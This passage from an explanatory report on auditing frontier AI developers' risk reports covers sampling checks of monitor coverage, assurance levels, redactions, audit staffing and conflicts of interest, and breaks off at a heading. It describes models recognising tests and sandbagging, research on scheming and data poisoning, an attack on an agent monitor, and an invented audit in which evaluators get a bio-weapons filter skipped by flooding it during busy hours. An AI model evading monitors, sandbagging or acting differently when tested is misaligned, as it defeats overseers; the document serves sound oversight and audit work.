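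Let *p* be the true share of sessions without monitoring. The chance that one randomly drawn session has a record is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 300 have one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* were 1%, this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor is therefore unlikely to find records for all 300 sessions if 1% or more of sessions escaped the monitor.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample has exactly a 5% chance:

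(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 sessions that is 3/300, or 1%.

The sample does not prove the company's claim that its monitor covers every session, although a single gap would have been enough to disprove it. If the agents ran two million sessions last month, the result is compatible with the monitor having missed nearly 20,000 of them. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean sessions to lower the bound to 0.1%, and would have to check every session to lower it to zero.

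The bound also applies only to sessions on the list. If the monitoring system produced the list, the check is circular, because a session that the monitor missed would not appear there. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a severe form of this problem, since the setting that turned off the filter also turned off the logging. The auditor should get the list from another source. Computing records are a good candidate, because an agent cannot run without using computing power.

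Even with a complete list, a random sample can easily miss gaps that are all in one small area. Suppose one experimental tool accounts for 0.2% of sessions and has no monitoring at all. The chance that the sample of 300 includes none of its sessions is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. Yet the most capable agents may well have the fewest restrictions in an experimental tool. The auditor should therefore sample each tool and team separately, and take larger samples where the danger is greater.

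Finally, a monitor can record a session but fail to flag harmful behaviour in it. Charnock and colleagues want an assessment to also cover whether monitors flag such behaviour reliably and whether staff review the flags properly. An auditor could test the monitors by planting harmful sessions, much as METR's employee tested Anthropic's monitors by attacking them. If the monitor caught all of 50 planted sessions, the same formula would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 6%, but only for attacks like those the auditor had thought of.

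A careful auditor would therefore report that they found no gaps in 300 sessions drawn from a named list for a named month, and that the sample cannot exclude gaps in up to about 1% of the listed sessions. This claim is much weaker than the one in the risk report, but it may still be valuable if the auditor has also checked the list against computing records.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The less an auditor could verify, the less a reader should trust the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much trust an audit deserves. At the lower two levels, the auditor can find honest mistakes and carelessness, but only the upper two are meant to deal with a company that is trying to deceive.

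| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's word | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through a customer-style interface, with some internal information | Heavy | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
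| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Moderate: documents guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine any system or decision | Low, though the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
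| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Almost none | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The sampling example would fit within AAL-2. The auditor used logs instead of accepting the company's statement, but had to trust that the list was accurate and that the sampled month was typical.

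Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for the largest developers, who may have more trouble finding qualified auditors than paying them.

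They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, for three reasons. First, an auditor at these levels must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, but small actions can matter a great deal. Someone can disable a safety feature with a simple change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Proving that nobody has done such a thing is far harder than examining what the company provides.

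The second difficulty is that a company can change a system almost instantly, so an auditor needs tools that detect every important change and prompt a new examination. The third is secrecy. The information that would convince a sceptic is often what a company or government most wants to protect, a conflict that arms inspectors have also faced for decades.

The possible technical solutions are immature. Complete accounting for computing power could limit the size of any hidden training run. Zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computation to be practical at this scale. Researchers have also run evaluations in which neither side saw the other's secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready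 in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

Some simpler methods that have been suggested, such as rewards for whistleblowers and embedded auditors who watch continuously, could come sooner. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access is therefore a step towards the upper levels. It does little about completeness, though, because an embedded auditor who doesn't know that a system exists won't ask to see it.

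### The company's comments on the draft

Before an audit is published, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed. Auditors of complicated systems make mistakes, and a false accusation could do serious damage. But correcting facts can turn into negotiating the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the company's objections and how the auditor handled them, and to send unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process.

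METR's arrangements with Anthropic have varied. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it for publication in Anthropic's system card. In the October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes, mostly to wording, after Anthropic's feedback, and disclosed this. The second arrangement is better for readers, although Anthropic still had a veto.

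Sometimes the company changes its report instead. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. METR did the same in May for the February report's section on automated research. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the first version lacked. If a company could quietly repair its report before the auditor published anything, readers of a clean opinion would not learn how weak the original case had been.

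### METR's newest review

The newest outside review of a company's risk report is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data, whereas the October reviewers worked from the report alone.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are consistent, since a warning threshold should come well before a catastrophe. The second may matter more, because a company's safety framework is supposed to prompt action when a model crosses a threshold, regardless of the present risk.

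On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

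Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would be useful to its rivals and could worsen the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second expert might reach a different conclusion, but the public cannot ask one to review the hidden evidence.

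Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier study of AI agents inside four companies. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Redaction was probably more of a problem in the later work because it dealt with the speed of a company's research, which is one of a company's most valuable secrets.

### What the final report should contain

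Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its assurance level, the conclusion with any reservations, the reasoning behind it, and recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

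This last safeguard would take little effort and would improve on the Illinois act, which lets the company make the cuts if it describes and justifies them. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the auditor keeps editorial control and says whether any cut affects the conclusions. METR's November publications come close to this. Charnock and colleagues would also have the company publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and how.

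A good conclusion is narrow. It states how long the evaluation lasted, what access the auditor had and what the auditor found, without vouching for the company. An opinion that a developer is "safe" would be worthless at any assurance level. In one example that Brundage and colleagues offer for AAL-1, the auditor concludes only that a three-week evaluation through a programming interface found no evidence of a particular ability.

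### When a conclusion lapses

Financial auditors usually give an opinion on a year that has ended, and the accounts for that year stay largely fixed, but an AI company may change its models and safeguards every week. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach validity conditions to each conclusion, including the model's version, its safety settings and how people can access it. When one of these changes materially, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor has reviewed it again.

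Many ordinary events could have this effect, such as the company releasing a new model, giving an agent a new tool, or relaxing or replacing a filter. A serious incident should also prompt a new review, since it may show that an assumption was wrong from the start. Brundage and colleagues think a thorough assessment once or twice a year would be enough for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, but they want automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

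It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet for AI. If the threshold is too low, every software update invalidates the audit and everyone soon ignores the warnings. If it is too high, the company can change its system gradually until the audit no longer describes it.

Anthropic tried to deal with this in its first trial risk report, in 2025, by arguing that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Stating the scope lets readers see which new models the old argument does not cover. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1.

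Delay can also make a review out of date. METR's November review covered the models of 15 July, about sixteen weeks earlier, and METR had already published its evaluation of the newer Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The companion study partly made up for this by examining the company as it was in October. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident.

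### Models that recognise tests

An auditor's tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. This assumption is doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but it makes that possibility hard to exclude. An auditor would naturally compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. At that rate, though, only about 12 of every 300 test runs would fall into the second group, which is too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The 3/*n* formula doesn't solve the problem either, because 300 clean tests only limit the rate of bad behaviour in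 tests. They are weak evidence about real work if the model can tell the two apart.

Anthropic's August report acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Apollo Research gives this awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model from outside is insufficient. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors at AAL-2 use access to a model's internals to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

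Auditors can also rely less on tests and more on records of the company's agents doing ordinary work, where a model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. But routine work may seldom give an agent the chance to do serious harm, so an auditor could read thousands of sessions without finding one where the agent had that chance.

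## What must an audit team know, and how can it combine technical and practical experience?

No single profession prepares people for every part of auditing a risk report. If a developer claims that its filter keeps people from using a model to make a biological weapon, the audit team has to attack the filter, understand the biology, trace every route into the model and find out who approved exceptions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists seven relevant fields: machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing, and the field in which the system is used. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds business processes, corporate governance and AI's effects on society.

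Few people would quarrel with these lists, but they don't show how an audit fails when a skill is missing.

### Skills and failures, task by task

| Task | What the team must know | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | How to draw out a model's full ability, and how attackers get round safeguards | The team reports that the model can't do something when the testers merely asked badly |
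| Checking security | How intruders and insiders move through a company's systems, and attacks specific to AI | The team examines the public product and misses an internal tool that reaches the same model |
| Judging the danger | The subject itself, such as virology | The team can't tell an answer that would help a weapon-maker from one in any textbook |
| Reviewing governance | How companies make and record decisions, and who can overrule whom | The team accepts a safety approval from a manager whose bonus depends on the launch |
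| Gathering evidence and sampling | How to establish a complete list before drawing a sample from it | The team finds no faults in a sample that excluded the faulty part |
| Reporting | How to word a conclusion that goes no further than the evidence, and defend it | Readers take a finding about one filter as a verdict on the company |

The team may not notice some of these failures itself. A weak attack will fail even against a bad filter, so a team without skilled testers will be reassured whether or not the filter works. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* asks auditors who lack some expertise to state how this affects their conclusions. This is sensible, but a team can only do it if it knows which expertise it lacks.

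Audits can also miss risks that fall between specialists' areas of work. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may hire information security assessors separately from its AI auditor. The security assessors might check whether an outsider could steal the training data, while the AI auditor tests the finished model. Neither would necessarily check for data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to see the security findings and look for gaps.

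Implementation experience helps with every task in the table, because people who have run a safeguard know the ordinary ways it stops working. For example, an engineer widens an exemption to satisfy an angry customer, or a temporary setting stays in place long after the emergency. These failures rarely appear in a policy document, and an evaluator who attacks the model through its public interface may never find them.

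### Technical evaluators and assurance professionals

In November 2026 Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, argued that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, what new capabilities they have and how someone might attack them. Assurance professionals, who check companies' claims for outside readers, have experience examining governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

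The main argument for including assurance professionals is that they are better placed to hold firm when the company objects. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw, and a developer who disputes it or pushes for a narrower scope. The evaluator must then defend the evidence. Accountants and security auditors have spent decades writing rules on competence, independence and quality review, so an auditor under pressure can point to a rule and a professional body. A researcher who depends on the developer's goodwill for future access has less support.

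Technical evaluators reply that an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without learning whether those procedures stop anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking, because once a measure becomes a target, companies work on the measure instead of the danger behind it. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI systems change within months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep using loosely structured attacks alongside standard procedures, because such attacks can find failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

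SOC 2, a common examination of how service companies protect their customers' systems and data, shows how AI could change faster than audit standards and how commercial pressure can undermine audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, proposed new criteria at the end of October 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. Eleven weeks is a reasonable time for consultation, but a leading AI developer could release a new model before it ends. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Such promises also give firms an obvious reason to prefer checklists.

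Replacing the accountants with researchers would not solve this. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if standards are too flexible, companies can shop around for a favourable opinion and auditors can do less thorough work.

The skills also don't divide as neatly by profession as Desai's account suggests. METR, an evaluator, caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. It may be easier to teach a careful researcher about evidence than to teach an accountant to attack a language model, although METR is only one organisation and probably an unusually careful one.

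### Does an auditor's background change the findings?

The best evidence that it does is from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly to check whether suppliers were following the labour rules of the brands that bought from them. The auditors used the same yes-or-no items everywhere, such as whether an emergency exit was locked, and the average audit reported 6.5 violations.

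Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams. They controlled for the year, team size, who paid and how many audits the factory had already had. The auditing company told them it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which makes it less likely that the best auditors went to the worst factories.

Experience mattered, though with diminishing returns. In the study's statistical model, the expected number of violations is proportional to

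e^(0.07*t* − 0.004*t*²)

where *t* is the number of years that the longest-serving team member has worked at the auditing company. When *t* rises from one year to five, the exponent rises from 0.066 to 0.25, so the team reports about 20% more violations. On these rounded figures the effect peaks at about nine years.

Training in practical auditing skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll, was also associated with more violations. Each extra course that the team's best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Short and colleagues found no clear effect from training in the rules of a particular certification scheme, or from having someone with a graduate degree on the team. The result for degrees may be weak evidence about education in general, because nearly all the auditors already had a bachelor's degree.

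Teams with someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and become friendly with managers. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams reported about 0.35 more violations, and mixed teams reported nearly half a violation more.

Research on government inspectors, reviewed by Short and colleagues, suggests that a longer list of violations does not necessarily mean a better audit. Bardach and Kagan described new inspectors who cited every breach because they knew too little about the industry to judge which ones were dangerous. Experienced inspectors sometimes let minor breaches pass, so a novice could report more violations than an expert while understanding the factory less well. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) found that inspectors with a continuing relationship with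 a company imposed milder penalties, which fits the result for returning auditors.

The findings on practical skill and familiarity probably carry over to AI. Managers of factory auditors told Short and colleagues that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labour when no children are present during the audit. An AI auditor similarly has to find traces of a model or setting that the company has not shown them. The results on training suggest that a course on a new AI standard may help auditors less than practice in finding what a company has missed.

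We can't assume the effects would be the same size in AI audits, because factory auditors check settled rules, which AI auditors don't yet have. Short and colleagues also did not test whether scientific specialists improve an audit, so their study supports the assurance professionals' case more than the evaluators'. Finally, a count of violations gives a locked exit the same weight as any other violation. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

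### Four ways to build the team

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework: the Big Four accounting firms, evaluators such as METR, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms, law firms or combinations of these. The minimal version of the review uses a Big Four firm alone, a more ambitious version adds an evaluation firm, and the most comprehensive pairs a Big Four firm with subject experts.

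All three versions include an accounting firm, which makes sense for checking whether a company kept its promises. But the hardest question in auditing a risk report is often whether the evidence supports a technical conclusion, and an accounting firm is less suited to that. Homewood and colleagues explicitly do not assess whether a framework is adequate. For a risk report, there is a good case for having an evaluator lead the audit and hiring accountants as specialists.

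The simplest arrangement is for one firm to employ all the specialists. PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms, says its AI assurance teams combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in risk management, internal controls and auditing. If that is accurate, the client needs only one contract and can hold one firm responsible, and the specialists learn from each other over several audits. But a large firm may also want to sell advice to the companies it audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest. An accounting firm would also have to compete with AI developers to recruit researchers.

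Brundage and colleagues expect that many audits will instead need a lead auditor who hires specialist subcontractors. "Flow-down" agreements would pass duties in the main contract, such as confidentiality, to each subcontractor. Subcontracting lets a team include a virologist for three weeks without any audit firm employing one all year. But subcontractors see only their part of the work and may depend on the lead auditor for their next job.

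In a consortium, several organisations take on the audit as partners. An evaluator can object to a conclusion more easily as a partner than as a subcontractor, and the consortium could publish the evaluator's dissent. But the partners need to agree on the scope, the timetable and the wording of the report, which could take too long if a developer wants to release a model next month. Without a named lead, a consortium may also leave nobody responsible for gaps between the partners' work.

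The remaining option is a joint product, in which separate organisations each supply part of a standard package. The accounting profession has just begun to try this for AI.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

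The package pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up AIUC. The standard dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls, covering areas such as safety, security and reliability. An accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing and repeats it every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it. These updates partly answer the complaint that audit standards change too slowly.

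Desai calls the offering a promising step because it combines established assurance practice with technical tests. Her firm was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, so it stands to gain if the offering succeeds. She adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are also competent, independent and accountable.

Zeltser mainly objects to AIUC's many roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor and also decides what counts as an "AI agent", because AIUC-1 doesn't define the term. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a fair point about losses the policies cover, but the insurance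 business gives AIUC much less reason to worry about harm to people who could never claim on a policy, or about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

AIUC also helps clients before the audit, which is a further problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which the AIUC team looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and then works with the client to fix them before certification. Desai writes that when a firm helped design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny", and this applies to AIUC. The AICPA's separate authority helps with the SOC 2 half of the package, but AIUC-1 still depends on AIUC's own authority.

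The offering would not serve as an audit of a risk report in any case. A business buying an AI agent wants to know whether it will leak data or take unauthorised actions. A certificate for that agent would not show whether the developer had correctly estimated the danger from an unreleased model. The division of labour is still worth copying, with one organisation testing the model and another examining the records, provided that neither also helped the developer prepare.

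### Who answers for the whole audit?

An audit shared by several organisations can fail even if each does its own part properly. If nobody tests an internal tool, for example, the security firm could say it examined the systems on the lead auditor's list, the evaluator could say the tool was a security matter, and the lead could say it relied on both specialists. Brundage and colleagues call this "accountability dilution". They would make the lead auditor responsible for the entire audit, including its scope, assessments, conclusions and report.

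Making a lead auditor formally responsible for an audit may not ensure that it checks the work. A well-known firm could put its name on an audit done almost entirely by its subcontractors, and readers would trust the result because of a firm that had barely examined it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as such a "front", perhaps for a subcontractor whose conflicts of interest would have barred it from leading. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, and cite evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing.

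A signature should make a lead auditor more careful, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The published report could help by stating who did each part of the work and how many days they spent on it. An inspector could also ask the lead to explain the main technical finding without the specialist in the room. A lead who couldn't do this would have had no basis for accepting or rejecting the finding. The lead needs to know enough to ask why an attack failed and whether someone more skilled would have succeeded, but doesn't have to be the best hacker on the team.

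### Former employees, shares and waiting periods

Former employees know a developer's safeguards best, but many still own shares in it or would like to go back. Schellman describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic. That background is useful, but AIUC would need to disclose it carefully if it ever certified an Anthropic product.

The financial conflict can be large. A former engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000 if a critical audit cut the company's value by 1%. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit. They would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because so many experts own shares that a full ban might leave too few people. Anthropic takes the stricter position that no evaluator should hold any.

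Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice to remove the conflict of interest. Once the developer is listed on a stock market, an auditor might also own a small part of it through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues treat this as an indirect holding that a lead auditor should disclose. Shares in a rival could bias an auditor in the opposite direction, since the rival might gain from a damaging report. A rule about shares in the audited company alone wouldn't cover those shares.

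Share rules also don't address auditors who hope for a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues address this with cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. The ban on joining the developer after an audit matters more for someone hoping to return. But it asks specialists to give up some of the best-paid jobs in their field while it lasts, so some would presumably refuse to become auditors.

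The ban on moving from the developer to the auditor has a different drawback, because knowledge of a particular system goes out of date. At Anthropic's planned pace, a former employee who waited two years would miss four to eight risk reports. They would still know how safeguards tend to fail, but perhaps not how the current ones work.

Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task. For instance, a former safeguards engineer could explain where the company records exemptions without helping to decide whether they were acceptable. This seems a good compromise if the task is narrow. But the engineer may know so much more than the rest of the team that they start to adopt the engineer's judgement along with the facts. Written questions and answers would make this easier to detect.

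Auditors could also acquire inside knowledge without having worked for the developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes using auditors who are as technically qualified as subject experts. These auditors would first learn the company's systems, methods and standards. External auditors would need a long engagement and access to internal documents, training materials and source code. The paper also calls for periodically assigning new auditors to each team. The factory study supports this rotation, although it means paying to train auditors each time.

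Audit teams can find people with implementation experience outside AI developers. Banks run filters against fraud, and social media companies run them against illegal images. Someone who has managed one of these filters will know about false alarms, exemptions and failures under load, and may have no tie to any AI developer. They would need help understanding how language models differ from these systems, but an evaluator on the same team could provide it.

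### Staffing one invented audit

Suppose a developer claims in its risk report that a filter checks every message to its best model, and that the remaining risk from biological weapons is low. Ten people spend twelve weeks on the audit.

- The **lead auditor** has audited payment systems for fifteen years and owns no shares in any AI developer. She works on the audit throughout, writes the criteria and signs the report.
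- **Two evaluators** from a nonprofit attack the filter for six weeks each.
- A **security engineer** spends six weeks tracing every route to the model, using computing records instead of the company's own diagram.
- An **operations engineer** who ran fraud filters at a card company spends five weeks on how staff run this one.
- A **virologist** spends three weeks judging whether the answers that get past the filter would help someone make a weapon.
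- A **statistician** designs the samples and analyses the logs for four weeks.
- A **lawyer** who used to investigate industrial accidents spends four weeks reading approval records and interviewing staff.
- A **former employee** of the developer, who left eight months ago and still owns shares, answers written questions for three days. He sees no drafts, and the report discloses his shares.
- A **second partner** from the lead auditor's firm, who has had no part in the work, spends a week reviewing the file before she signs.

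This comes to about 48 person-weeks, which would cost around $950,000 at an assumed $20,000 a week. That is slightly less than the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at AAL-2, their moderate level. An audit under the Illinois act might have to exclude the former employee, because a court might count a subcontractor's shares as a forbidden financial interest.

For three weeks the evaluators fail to trick the filter. Then the operations engineer asks what happens when the filter is too busy to answer in time. Her card company used to let payments through when that happened, because blocking honest customers cost more than a little fraud. The former employee replies that this filter also has a time limit and says where to find the setting.

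The statistician finds that the filter skipped 9% of messages during the month's 20 busiest hours and none at other times. Those hours carried 4% of the traffic, so the filter skipped 0.04 × 0.09, or 0.36%, of all messages. A random sample of 300 messages would have had about a one-in-three chance of containing no skipped messages, since 0.9964³⁰⁰ is about 0.34.

The overall rate is only 0.36%, but one of the evaluators realises that an attacker could wait for a busy hour and send the same forbidden question repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of skipping the filter, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts skips it is 1 − 0.91²⁵, or about 91%. The evaluators try it, and the virologist finds that two of the answers go well beyond textbook material. The lawyer discovers that an engineer on night duty set the time limit during an outage and that nobody told the safety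 team.

The lead auditor concludes that the claim about every message is false and that the company's evidence no longer supports its "low" rating. In its comments on the draft, the company asks her to report only the 0.36% figure, which is accurate. She also reports the 91% figure because an attacker can choose when to try.

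## Who can do this work now, and are there enough of them?

Much of the outside checking of frontier AI developers that reaches the public comes from a few small nonprofits. They could probably help audit each leading company once a year if other firms supplied most of the staff, but they have too few people to keep a full team of their own inside every company.

### Nonprofit evaluators

METR, the busiest of them, lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. It is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from people who work at frontier AI companies, though the companies give it free access to their models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), generous donors and strong interest from candidates helped it grow between March and June, when it hired researchers from top PhD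 programmes and made some of its contractors employees.

METR's staff already have a lot to do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices. In an exercise METR published in October, another employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI also plans to have METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run yet of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR must fit this work around the research its tests depend on, and it tentatively plans to repeat its four-company risk report.

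A small organisation that holds several rivals' secrets is also a tempting target. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

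Critics worry more about METR's closeness to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that many of them would have to step aside under accountants' independence rules. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points seem right, so stricter independence rules would shrink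 an already small pool of evaluators.

Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs of scheming in training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is sending staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December to review the company's own alignment tests. Under the terms set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Krywko writes that in August Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that they were talking to an AI company's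 employees. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model at the developer's office may see more cautious answers than outside users do.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names a fourth assessor, Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic announced in October that its evaluators also include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and that it is in early talks with Hugging Face.

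Each of these groups covers part of a risk report. METR used to avoid the word "auditor", and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything".

### Government institutes, firms and universities

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. They have no stake in a developer's sales and can use secret information unavailable to nonprofits. But they can't force developers to submit models, and Anthropic refused to submit one to the British institute. Testing a model is also a narrower job than auditing a company. Governments rely on the same few experts as everyone else. METR lists the British institute as a donor, and the European Commission's AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing whether people could lose control of AI. If these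 government bodies expanded quickly, they might hire some of their new staff from METR.

Accounting firms, by contrast, employ far more people and know how to gather evidence, but they would have to hire or borrow people who can attack a model. Consultancies are in a similar position, although Accenture already works inside Anthropic as an evaluator.

Certification and security-testing firms sit somewhere in between. Schellman, which Desai runs, assesses companies' cybersecurity as well as their AI. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out things like how often a model writes insecure software. These firms know how a company's controls fail, but judging whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon is very different from finding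 a weak password policy, so they too would need specialists. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, not developers' risk reports.

Many people at universities have the right technical skills, and a few have used them for audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies. But a professor who teaches can't easily spend four months in a developer's office, and few departments are set up to protect a company's secrets or to answer for an audit opinion years later.

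### AVERI

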